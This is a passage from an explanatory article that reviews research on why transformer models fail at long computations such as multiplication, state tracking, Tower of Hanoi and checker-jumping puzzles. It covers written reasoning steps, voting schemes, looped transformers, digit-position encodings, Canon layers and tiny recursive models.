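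*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the long-range connections come from writing numbers on a single line. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a 321-parameter model that works on neighbouring cells is enough. This shows that multiplication does not in itself require a large network, but not whether training or architecture holds transformers back, because the paper changes the input, the architecture and the procedure at once.

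It is unclear how well the leading models of 2026 multiply without tools. AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still had trouble multiplying large numbers reliably. The University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, which describes work by Bai and colleagues, says that even state-of-the-art systems fail at four-digit multiplication. But the evidence Bai and colleagues cite for this is about GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B, and their own experiments used small networks.

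They also note that some recent proprietary models solve multi-digit multiplication but may use tools to do it. A correct answer from a commercial service does not show whether the network or a calculator did the multiplication. The 59% and 4% figures describe a model from early 2023 and are not evidence about current ones.

### How much data state tracking needs

Even when training can find a solution, the number of examples it needs may grow so fast that ordinary data never contains enough. Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how many examples are needed for state tracking, which means updating a record as new information arrives, such as the position in a chess game after each move. Their main task was to add a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by *m*. The running remainder is the state, and *m* is how many values it can take. Parity is the case *m* = 2.

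The study compared a six-layer transformer with recurrent networks, which read the input one item at a time and carry forward only a fixed-size memory. One of these was a single-layer LSTM, a design from 1997. For each setting, the study searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs, with different learning rates and random starts, learned the task. The experiments took more than 200,000 training runs.

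Each network trained in one of three formats. In the first, it was trained only on the final answer. In the second, it was scored on the running total at each number as it read the list. In the third, it wrote out all the running totals after reading the whole list. The table gives the number of examples needed for lists of two to ten numbers.

| What training supplies | Transformer, 2 states | LSTM, 2 states | Transformer, 20 states | LSTM, 20 states |
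|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 549 | 21 | not learned | not learned |
| Running total at each number | 313 | 4 | 190,900 | 934 |
| Running totals written afterwards | 198 | 692 | 3,800 | 409,100 |

When training scored the running total at each number, the transformer needed far more data than the LSTM, and the gap widened with more states and longer lists. Going from 2 to 20 states multiplied the data needed by about 610 for the transformer and about 230 for the LSTM. With five states and lists of up to 20 numbers, the transformer needed about 2 million examples and the LSTM needed 80.

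Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the network can look back at earlier items. A recurrent network cannot, so it has to update its state at every step, and the same update works at any length. A transformer can attend to the whole list at every position, so training does not particularly favour a step-by-step solution.

However, the transformer's disadvantage depends heavily on the format. It did much better when it could write the running totals afterwards, which gives it extra passes. With 20 states, it then needed 3,800 examples, about four times as many as the LSTM in its best format. With 100 states and lists of exactly 30 numbers, the transformer needed about 1,600 examples in the same format, compared with 23,700 for the LSTM at its best. So the claim that transformers need much more data as the state grows holds for learning without written steps, but not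 for every way of training them.

The transformer still had trouble with lists of varying length in all three formats. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the data needed to train one network on every length from 2 to 10 with the total needed to train a separate network for each length. If a network reuses what it learns at one length for the others, the single network should need much less data. This was true of the recurrent networks in the formats that suited them.

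The transformer never clearly benefited from training on all the lengths together. With written totals and five states, the single transformer needed about 3.6 times as much data as the nine transformers trained on separate lengths combined, possibly because the solutions for different lengths interfered with one another. The networks that shared little between lengths were also the ones that failed on lists longer than those in training.

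This is one way gaps in training text could make models of every size fail at the same point, as the first section suggested. The main experiments used only one size of transformer, so they do not show whether a larger one would share more between lengths or need fewer examples. Saparov and colleagues found that larger models learned written graph search from fewer examples, which suggests that more parameters can make up for some missing data.

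## Does writing out the steps remove the limit?

The theorems about depth apply to a single pass through the network, but a model makes another pass for each token it writes. A 32-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens before it answers has up to 32,000 sequential rounds of attention instead of 32, although only the written tokens carry results back to the first layer. If a task needs more rounds on larger instances, the model can therefore write more tokens instead of needing more layers.

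In 2019 Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved that a transformer with unlimited written steps can carry out any computation. It does so by imitating a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape of cells. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. The table stays the same size however long the input is, so a network of fixed size can store it. The network can then use its own text as the tape.

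This means that no architectural limit forces an ideal transformer of fixed size to fail at some *n*. Real models make mistakes and can attend to only a limited amount of text, so their written reasoning can still fail. The proof also does not show whether training finds the right weights.

### Problems longer than those in training

In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which tasks a transformer can learn from short worked examples and then solve at greater lengths. They built on C-RASP, the language whose programs can move information only by counting earlier positions. Earlier work considered an idealized learner that picks the simplest transformer consistent with all examples up to some length. This learner also succeeds on longer inputs if a C-RASP program can solve the task.

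Kraus and colleagues prove that even when the program writes a chain of thought, one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary, it can decide only questions in TC0, the class that contains everything a fixed-depth transformer can do in one pass. Written steps let a transformer express more, but on this account they don't expand what it can learn in a way that carries over to any length.

Researchers believe that two of the paper's tasks lie outside TC0: evaluating a nested true-or-false formula, and tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles. If so, the idealized learner must fail on them at some length beyond its training examples, though the theorem does not determine how far beyond.

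Imitating a Turing machine at unfamiliar lengths is hard because the model has to refer to any cell on the tape and find the most recent of several records about that cell. Kraus and colleagues solve the first problem by giving every cell its own token, which they call a signpost. They solve the second by recording only changes, with the old value next to the new one. If the records for a cell are 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1, the cell has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it now holds 1. The model can work this out by counting, without finding the latest record. They prove that, with an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealized learner can learn to imitate any Turing machine at any length, and the text grows only in proportion to the machine's running time.

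Real models have a fixed vocabulary, but they also read a limited amount of text. Kraus and colleagues note that a window of *N* tokens needs only *N*/2 signposts, so a 128,000-token window needs 64,000. At the width of Llama 3 8B, their vectors would add about 260 million parameters, or 3% of the model. The theorem would still apply if the cell numbers were written in digits, because digits are a fixed vocabulary, but using digits may still help at practical lengths.

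The negative result also depends on C-RASP being a good description of what transformers learn. C-RASP cannot look up an item by its content at every input length, but some of the small transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned to do this lookup on inputs up to eight times as long as those they were trained on. Real chains of thought may therefore be less limited than the theorem implies.

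Experiments support the narrower point that the format of the steps matters. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of up to 30 items and tested them on up to 60. On parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed on the longer strings, but one that recorded only changes succeeded at twice the training length. For the string 1101, that chain is "even, odd, even, odd", with one entry to start and one for each 1, so the model never has to keep its place in the string. On the shuffling task, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes helped further. Kraus and colleagues reported the best three runs for each format, chosen using validation problems that included longer ones, so a typical run would probably do worse.

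They also prompted Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B with five worked examples that used ordinary numbers as signposts. Accuracy on the shuffling and formula tasks generally rose for all three models, and the gain was larger on longer problems. The format still mattered after a tenfold increase in parameters.

### Four puzzles and a reported collapse

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that written reasoning has its own limit. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi. In checker jumping, the player swaps the positions of red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space. In river crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges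 stacks of blocks.

The number of moves grows at very different rates from puzzle to puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) derives the solution lengths for these puzzles and argues that three properties limit what a network can learn: the growth in solution length, the number of possible moves, and how local each move's effect is. The table lists the solution lengths alongside the puzzle sizes at which Shojaee and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed.

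| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Reported collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, *n* discs | 2^n − 1 moves | begins at 7 or 8 discs |
| Checker jumping, *n* of each colour | (n+1)² − 1 moves | about n = 4 (24 moves) |
| River crossing, *n* pairs | no single formula | about n = 3 (11 moves) |
| Blocks World, *n* blocks | proportional to *n* | n = 30 for DeepSeek-R1 |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on. It also tested o3-mini and a distilled 32-billion-parameter model. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The reasoning models stayed accurate on larger puzzles than their counterparts did, but the accuracy of every model fell to nearly zero on large enough puzzles. The size at which this happened varied between models, so the threshold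 is not the same for all of them.

As puzzles grew, the models first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although most were far below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how well reasoning models can use extra computation. When they put the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping into the prompt, the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

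### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed the collapse to the design of the tests. One objection was that the models run out of room, since a Tower of Hanoi answer takes about ten tokens per move. By Lawsen's own calculation, however, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 discs. An answer for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen's revised argument is that models stop before they reach the limit, and one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

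In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the tests with more than 12 discs and replied that models make their first wrong move early, around move 40 of 255 with eight discs and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. A model that abbreviates a correct solution leaves out moves but makes no illegal ones, so this is good evidence of real mistakes.

A small, constant error rate is enough to make accuracy collapse. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so if the error rate per move stays the same, the chance of success is roughly squared. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight discs, which implies errors in about 0.7% of moves. The same rate would give 81% with five discs, 43% with seven and 3% with nine, where R1's accuracy did collapse.

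Raju and Netrapalli tested this idea by fixing the puzzle at ten discs, labelling them in random order to rule out memorized solutions, and asking for only the first *c* moves. Accuracy collapsed as *c* grew, and the curve fitted their model of accumulating errors. They infer that the models' reasoning does not break down at a particular puzzle size. The mistakes don't come from random token choices, because R1 collapsed slightly earlier, at eight discs, when Shojaee and colleagues set its temperature to zero.

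Lawsen's second objection invalidated part of the data. River crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet the original test counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

That failure did not extend to all river crossings. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings. It had little trouble when the boat held two people, as in the three-pair puzzle, or when it held four, even with 100 pairs. The 100-pair puzzle needs about 200 moves, but they repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one returns. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length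 is therefore a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings may be rare in training text.

For the third objection, Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though in only a few trials. Writing out all 32,767 moves would take over 300,000 tokens. The models can evidently write down the method, but in this test a computer carries it out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data. They also say they wanted to measure whether a model can follow the steps itself.

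Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the last answer had reached. Every answer was short, but the model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together began to struggle at four discs, often moving discs back and forth legally without reaching the goal. Each setting had only ten trials, but the output limit clearly can't explain the whole collapse.

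### GPT-5 with and without written reasoning

Altabaa and colleagues isolated the effect of written steps by giving GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning switched off and at medium effort. Without reasoning, none of the five language models they tested could do more at 128 items than check for a symbol or a link. With reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the 27 versions of their tasks at every size up to 128. It succeeded at both path-finding tasks, which researchers believe no fixed-depth transformer can solve in one pass at every size.

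GPT-5 failed on nested brackets, on binary addition, and on checking whether three items retrieved from a list are all ones. Altabaa and colleagues attribute the bracket failures to the answer format, which required the model to list every bracket that could legally follow each prefix of the string. At n = 128, the string has 256 brackets, so the answer contains 257 lists. Binary addition also has a long answer, with 129 bits that must all be right. Depending on the format, between 3% and 25% of GPT-5's addition answers ran out of tokens, but excluding them would not change which tasks count as solved.

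Most of the exceptions require a long exact output, while most of the successes require a single bit or symbol. The test shows that written steps matter a great deal at a fixed size, but it covers only one reasoning model, so it can't show whether a larger model would gain more from them.

### Keeping track of a long procedure

Most of GPT-5's tasks required it to find its own method. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, removed that requirement by giving every step in the prompt. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2, and continues with instructions such as S3 = S1 + S2 and S4 = S3 − S2. The model must return the last value. They tested 15 models, from 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, on 55,000 procedures of 5 to 95 steps.

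Average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. With a single error rate per step, it would have fallen to about 0.02%, so the average must combine models and procedures with very different error rates.

Average accuracy also fell by about 24 points when a step could use values from up to seven steps earlier instead of only the previous one, though the operations were the same. Panda and colleagues conclude that many failures come from losing track of intermediate values rather than from wrong arithmetic. Some answers ended before all the steps were done, and others contained no final answer. When a model's first answer was wrong, it almost never gave a right one afterward.

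However, the tests don't fully separate tracking values from doing arithmetic. One version uses only multiplication and starts with numbers between 10 and 100. After 95 steps, the result has more than 90 digits and must match the reference to three decimal places. Few of the failures on such procedures can be attributed to poor tracking. Panda and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so some of the reasoning models may have got stuck repeating themselves.

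Qwen3 4B, a small model, and Kimi K2.5, the largest at 1.1 trillion parameters, were among the models that lost the most accuracy. Each lost more than 55 points between 5 and 95 steps. These similar losses do not mean that the two models fail at the same length, because only a model that does well on short procedures can lose that much. Two models with 7 billion parameters barely declined because they did badly at every length.

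### A million steps without an error

If many failures come from losing track in a long text, one remedy is to keep the text short. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a wrong move. They used a separate call to a language model for each move. The prompt contained the strategy, the position of the discs and the previous move, but none of the earlier moves, and the model returned the next move and the new position.

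At this length, even a very reliable model needs error correction. If one call in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If each answer is right with probability *p* and there is one wrong alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

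1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance. The table shows what the formula implies for a 95% chance of success.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Lead needed | Average answers per move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2 |

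The lead a task needs grows only with the logarithm of its length, so the total cost grows little faster than the number of moves. This depends on splitting the task into single moves. If one call makes *m* moves, two answers agree only when all *m* moves match. According to the cost formula, if 1% of moves are wrong, the whole task would be about twice as expensive with 100 moves per call as with one, and more than 10,000 times as expensive with 1,000.

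Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a relatively small model without extended reasoning. Such models did about as well as more advanced reasoning models in tests on single moves, so the best choice was the cheapest reliable model. They estimate that using it saved thousands of dollars over other proprietary models, and that gpt-oss-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters, would have been cheaper still. With a required lead of three, the run needed at least 3.1 million answers.

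Its error rate per move also stayed about the same as the number of discs grew. Errors became more frequent as the conversations got longer in Sinha and colleagues' work, but the text in Meyerson and colleagues' system never gets longer.

The system also discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Very long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, and when two answers for the same move were both wrong, they often had one of these faults. The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, and discarding such answers brings the remaining errors closer to that. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

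Much of the work happened outside the model. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as one step. An ordinary program stored the position of the discs, passed it to the next call, counted the votes and checked the format. The researchers could measure the error rate beforehand because they already knew the right move at each step. The Tower of Hanoi suits this approach because the next move depends only on the current position and the previous move. Many real tasks have no such compact state, and nobody knows in advance how to divide them into steps.

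### Steps that voting cannot fix

Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show in *LEAD* that this condition fails for some moves in checker jumping. They gave models the strategy and asked for one move at a time, as Meyerson and colleagues did. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every move. In checker jumping, it got most moves right almost every time, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it got a few wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 also got some moves wrong more than half the time with 15 checkers of each colour. Adding votes on these moves makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

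Pushkin and Abbé's own method, LEAD, collects several independent answers for each move and accepts the move if they all agree. If they disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD chooses the disputed move by a vote over what those predictions imply. Planning ahead can expose a wrong move that looks right in isolation. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved the whole puzzle.

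| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With ordinary voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always succeeds with 14 or 16 checkers and never with 15 or 17, so it has no single failure threshold. The difficult moves also differ between models, and Pushkin and Abbé conclude that they reflect the individual model and not a universal limit of the task. If the transformer's design made certain moves hard, we would expect the models to fail on the same ones.

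These scores are far better than those Shojaee and colleagues reported for earlier models, which collapsed at about four checkers. But the earlier models had to write the whole solution in one reply, while GPT-5.2 had the strategy and worked one move at a time. The better results on the same puzzle still show that neither 24 moves nor 200 is a fixed limit for transformers. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, so current ones may do better.

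### Parameters, tokens, reinforcement learning or tools

GPT-5 used the same weights with its reasoning on and off, so the clearest gain comes from the written tokens. Reinforcement learning affects how well a model uses those tokens. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models without extended reasoning extra attempts, so that both versions used the same number of tokens. The models without reasoning did better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on the largest. Since the token counts were equal, the reasoning models' advantage on medium puzzles can't come from the number of tokens alone. For DeepSeek, this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning, because R1 and V3 have the same size and design.

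Tools take over work that the model would otherwise do. When a model writes a program for 15 discs, the computer makes the moves. In the million-move run, ordinary software kept track of the position. Neither result shows that a model can carry out long procedures by itself, but forecasts of what AI systems can do should count both.

Larger models seem to benefit more than smaller ones from writing out steps, at least on addition. Laber and colleagues' largest distilled model, writing out its steps, handled lists about 14 times as long as the smallest did. In Yang and colleagues' single-pass tests, by contrast, larger models mostly gained only a few points. The tasks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive. The reinforcement learning studies are no more informative about size, because none trained a range of sizes both with and without reinforcement learning.

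Voting tends to reduce the advantage of size. Based on Laber and colleagues' data, the smallest distilled model makes an error on about 3.7% of the numbers it adds, and the largest on about 0.27%. If those rates applied to a million steps, the voting formula would require a lead of six votes for the smaller model and three for the larger. The smaller model would need about twice as many answers per step, but it has only a forty-seventh of the parameters, so it would probably use less computation overall. A better model would still be worth using on steps that the smaller one usually gets wrong, such as the hard moves in checker jumping, because more votes cannot correct those.

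## Can a different architecture do what more parameters do not?

Voting and written steps leave the network unchanged. Changing its design is another way to test whether a shortage of parameters causes the failures. Suppose a small network with an altered design and a much larger standard transformer train on the same examples, and only the small one solves the task. The larger network did not lack parameters, so either its design could not express a solution or its inductive bias kept training from finding one.

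If a small network with a different architecture solves a task that a larger transformer fails, the difference can be attributed to architecture only if both were trained on matched data and evaluated on a matched test. Even then, other training might let the transformer succeed, and the small network may owe its success to knowledge of the task that its designers built in.

### Running the same layers again

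A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, runs some of its layers several times for each token. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, write the basic form as

h(r+1) = F(h(r)), for r = 0, 1, …, R − 1

where h is the network's internal vectors and F is a block of layers whose weights stay the same on every run. If the block has L layers, the model applies L × R layers but stores weights for only L. Depth can therefore grow while the parameter count stays fixed.

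In 2025 Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues trained a standard 24-layer transformer and a looped one that runs 12 layers twice, each on 250 billion tokens. Both apply 24 layers to each token, but the looped model has half as many distinct layers. The looped model averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for the standard model, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 7.90 against 7.40 (lower is better).

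Looping fewer layers to reach a depth of 24 did not reliably beat the standard 24-layer model. Running 8 layers three times scored 0.9 points below the standard model, 6 layers four times scored 0.5 above it, and 4 layers six times scored 4.5 below it. This uneven pattern suggests that chance differences between runs may account for part of the five-point gain. However, all four looped models beat standard models that ran the same number of distinct layers only once, so extra depth did help at a fixed parameter count.

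Running the loop more times can also improve a model that has finished training. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to everyday scenes, a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters scored 58.5% when it ran its four-layer block 8 times, 64.7% with 16 runs and 65.2% with 32. Its speed fell from 726 tokens per second to 380 and then 201, so looping saves parameters but not computation.

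Kohli and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on failure thresholds. They trained a model that runs a four-layer block eight times, using problems with up to 12 hops. Le and colleagues report that running the block more times let the model solve some problems with more hops than any in training. The extra runs added depth but no parameters, so depth alone moved the point of failure.

Saunshi and colleagues also proved that a looped transformer can reproduce *m* written reasoning steps in *m* runs of its block. But their construction adds *m* token positions, wider vectors and more attention heads, so the theorem does not show that looping alone can replace a chain of thought.

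### Facts that the upper layers cannot use

Looping can also fix a failure that more depth does not. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on 40,000 invented facts, such as "entity 0, relation 0 → entity 1". The training data also contained 273,600 two-hop questions with answers, but these used only 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. This design separates the two hops, which was not possible with Karmim and colleagues' biographies.

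The standard network had eight layers and a width of 768. The looped network ran one four-layer block twice, so it had about half as many parameters in its layers. The table gives accuracy on new two-hop questions, grouped by whether each fact had appeared in two-hop training questions.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard | Looped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeared | Appeared | about 100% | 100% |
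| Did not appear | Appeared | over 80% | 97% |
| Appeared | Did not appear | near 0% | 97% |
| Did not appear | Did not appear | near 0% | 84% |

For the standard network, only the second fact matters much, for a reason similar to the earlier account of facts stored in layers already passed. In training on single facts, the lower layers do the lookup and the upper layers only turn the result into an output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive the bridge entity as an internal vector and have to look up a fact they never learned.

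Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by blocking attention in the top three layers. This made little difference for single facts, but accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to nearly zero. They also compared a bridge entity's vector in the fifth layer with its vector after the first layer when the entity is an input token. The similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one. Because the looped network uses the same weights for both halves, training pushes it towards a common format. The lower layers, where the fact is stored, can then use the bridge entity's vector on the second run.

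A standard transformer can also represent a solution. Zhang and colleagues trained one in the ordinary way for 263 hours, then trained its top three layers for less than an hour more on the neglected facts, supplied as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the network had failed, although it was given no new two-hop questions. So the obstacle was learning the solution. In effect, the extra training stores another copy of the facts in the upper layers, whereas a looped network needs only one.

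Size did matter for the looped network. With four layers in total, it scored only about 10% on the hardest questions, and networks with up to 24 layers did better. This may explain why Zhang and colleagues report about 60% on the hardest questions in one place and 84% in another. The improvement also varied with the setting. On natural-language facts from Wikidata, looped networks scored 62% and 66% on the hardest questions, depending on the type of transformer.

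Karmim and colleagues' standard networks did not improve on similar questions as they grew. The two studies used different data, so this is not a matched comparison, but together they suggest that reusing layers works better than adding them.

### Telling the network which digits line up

To add two long numbers, a network has to match digits of the same place value. A standard position encoding records where a token is in the text, but the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. A network trained on short sums may therefore match the wrong digits in long ones.

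In 2024 Sean McLeish and colleagues introduced Abacus embeddings, which give every digit an extra vector that encodes its place within its own number. They also wrote each number with its ones digit first, so 482 + 915 becomes 284 + 519. The 2 and the 5 then share one vector, and the 8 and the 1 share the next. During training they numbered the places from a random starting value, so that the network also learned to use the vectors needed for longer numbers. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit additions.

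Hanseul Cho and colleagues proposed position coupling the same year. It gives the same position number to digits with the same place value in the two inputs and the answer. With it, a one-layer transformer trained on sums of up to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 200 digits.

These gains are much larger than any effect of size in the earlier experiments on length. Altabaa and colleagues tested 27 configurations for length generalization, and none succeeded at binary addition. They cite the work on digit positions as a sign that transformers can express addition but have trouble learning it.

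The drawback is that someone has to know which tokens correspond. Matching digits by place value helps with addition but not with retrieving an item from a list. No encoding in Altabaa and colleagues' tests worked for every task, yet a language model has to handle them all with one design.

### Mixing neighbouring tokens

Canon layers are a more general change. Attention searches the entire preceding text even when a token needs only the word just before it, and Allen-Zhu's name for the layers plays on the idea of shooting a bird with a cannon. A Canon layer instead adds to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the vectors of the three tokens before it:

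h′(t) = h(t) + w₀ ⊙ h(t) + w₁ ⊙ h(t−1) + w₂ ⊙ h(t−2) + w₃ ⊙ h(t−3)

Here ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so each Canon layer needs only four weights per entry. At a width of 4,096 that is 16,384 weights, about a thousandth of the number in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Putting Canon layers at four places in every transformer layer increases the parameter count by 0.07% to 0.15% and, in an optimized version, the time per training step by 2% to 3%.

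Allen-Zhu's 64 pretraining runs included matched transformers with and without this change. The table shows their scores after 1 trillion training tokens on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and BabiLong, a set of questions about facts scattered through a long text.

| | 1.3B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, standard | 44.5 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| MMLU, with Canon | 47.0 | 56.1 | 62.4 |
| BabiLong, standard | 36.0 | 42.4 | 51.3 |
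| BabiLong, with Canon | 45.3 | 49.4 | 55.3 |

On MMLU, increasing size helps much more than adding Canon. Going from 1.3 to 3 billion parameters adds 8.7 points, while Canon adds 2.5 to the smaller model. But on BabiLong, the 1.3-billion-parameter model with Canon beats the standard 3-billion one. The difference is greatest on a simple retrieval task, in which the model reads five people's birth years mixed with 4,000 tokens of unrelated text and must recall one. At 1.3 billion parameters, Canon raises accuracy from 39.8% to 93.1%, close to the 94.6% of the 8-billion-parameter model with Canon.

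The design change made up for smaller model size when the task was to find information in the prompt, but only slightly when it was to recall stored knowledge. Even at 8 billion parameters, the models with this change could not reliably do two-hop reasoning. The version with Canon also applies its position encoding to only a quarter of each attention head, so the gains can't be attributed to Canon alone.

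Canon also reduced the number of training tokens needed to reach the standard model's final MMLU score, by about 28% for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 25% to 37% in the other settings. Allen-Zhu compared the two architectures at two learning rates in each of four settings, and Canon had the higher average over 13 standard benchmarks in all eight comparisons.

In smaller experiments, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, these benefits were generally smaller than the differences between runs with different random starts. Allen-Zhu first found them in networks with under 100 million parameters, trained on synthetic tasks designed to isolate one skill at a time.

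Benchmarks that measure the wrong thing can hide differences between architectures, even in large runs. One of Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter linear models, which have no attention, averaged 67.9 on the 13 benchmarks, and a transformer with Canon averaged 67.1. But when the birth-year task included 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the linear model recalled the right year 68.2% of the time and the transformer 98.2%, although both had enough memory for five names and years. An unchanged benchmark average is therefore poor evidence that a new architecture or a larger model leaves reasoning unchanged.

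### Tiny recursive models

The most dramatic claims for design over size concern two puzzle-solving networks from 2025. In June, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters in two looped modules, one of which updates more often than the other. In October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal replaced the two modules with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It repeatedly revises a working vector, then uses that vector to revise its draft answer.

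The researchers trained these networks from scratch on about 1,000 examples each of Sudoku and mazes. They also tested them on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, as reported by Jolicoeur-Martineau.

| Model | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
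|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no recursion | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55 | 75 | 40 | 5 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 75 | 85 | 45 | 8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87 | 0 | 30 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0 | 0 | 16 | 1 |

DeepSeek-R1 is nearly 100,000 times the size of the 7-million-parameter TRM and scored lower on every test. But R1 was given these puzzles in a prompt, while the small networks had trained on puzzles of the same kind, so their training data did not match. The transformer without recursion is a fairer comparison because it had as many parameters as HRM and trained on the same puzzles. It solved no Sudokus and half as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles as HRM.

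ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC tests, re-examined HRM in August 2025. On hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. Replacing its two-module hierarchy with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. Much of the performance came from an outer loop in which the network repeatedly refines its own output, particularly from using this loop during training. Turning, reflecting and recolouring the puzzles to make more training examples also helped.

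Jolicoeur-Martineau's tests suggest that TRM's performance depends on how its recursion is trained. TRM scored 87% on Sudoku when the training signal passed back through a full cycle of revisions and 57% when the signal passed through only the last revision. A four-layer version with twice the parameters but fewer revisions scored about 80%.

Antonio Roye-Azar and colleagues later attributed part of TRM's ARC-AGI-1 score to other parts of the method. Voting over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 points, and TRM reached most of its final accuracy after the first round of recursion. TRM also learns a separate label for each puzzle, and its accuracy fell to zero when they replaced the label with a blank. It trains on the example pairs of the puzzles it is tested on, so it cannot attempt a puzzle whose examples were missing from its training.

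Large models have since overtaken these ARC scores. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version of the test. The tiny models still show that a recursive design can do much more than a single pass with the same parameters and data, but not that small networks can replace large ones.

### Perfect generalization with 280 parameters

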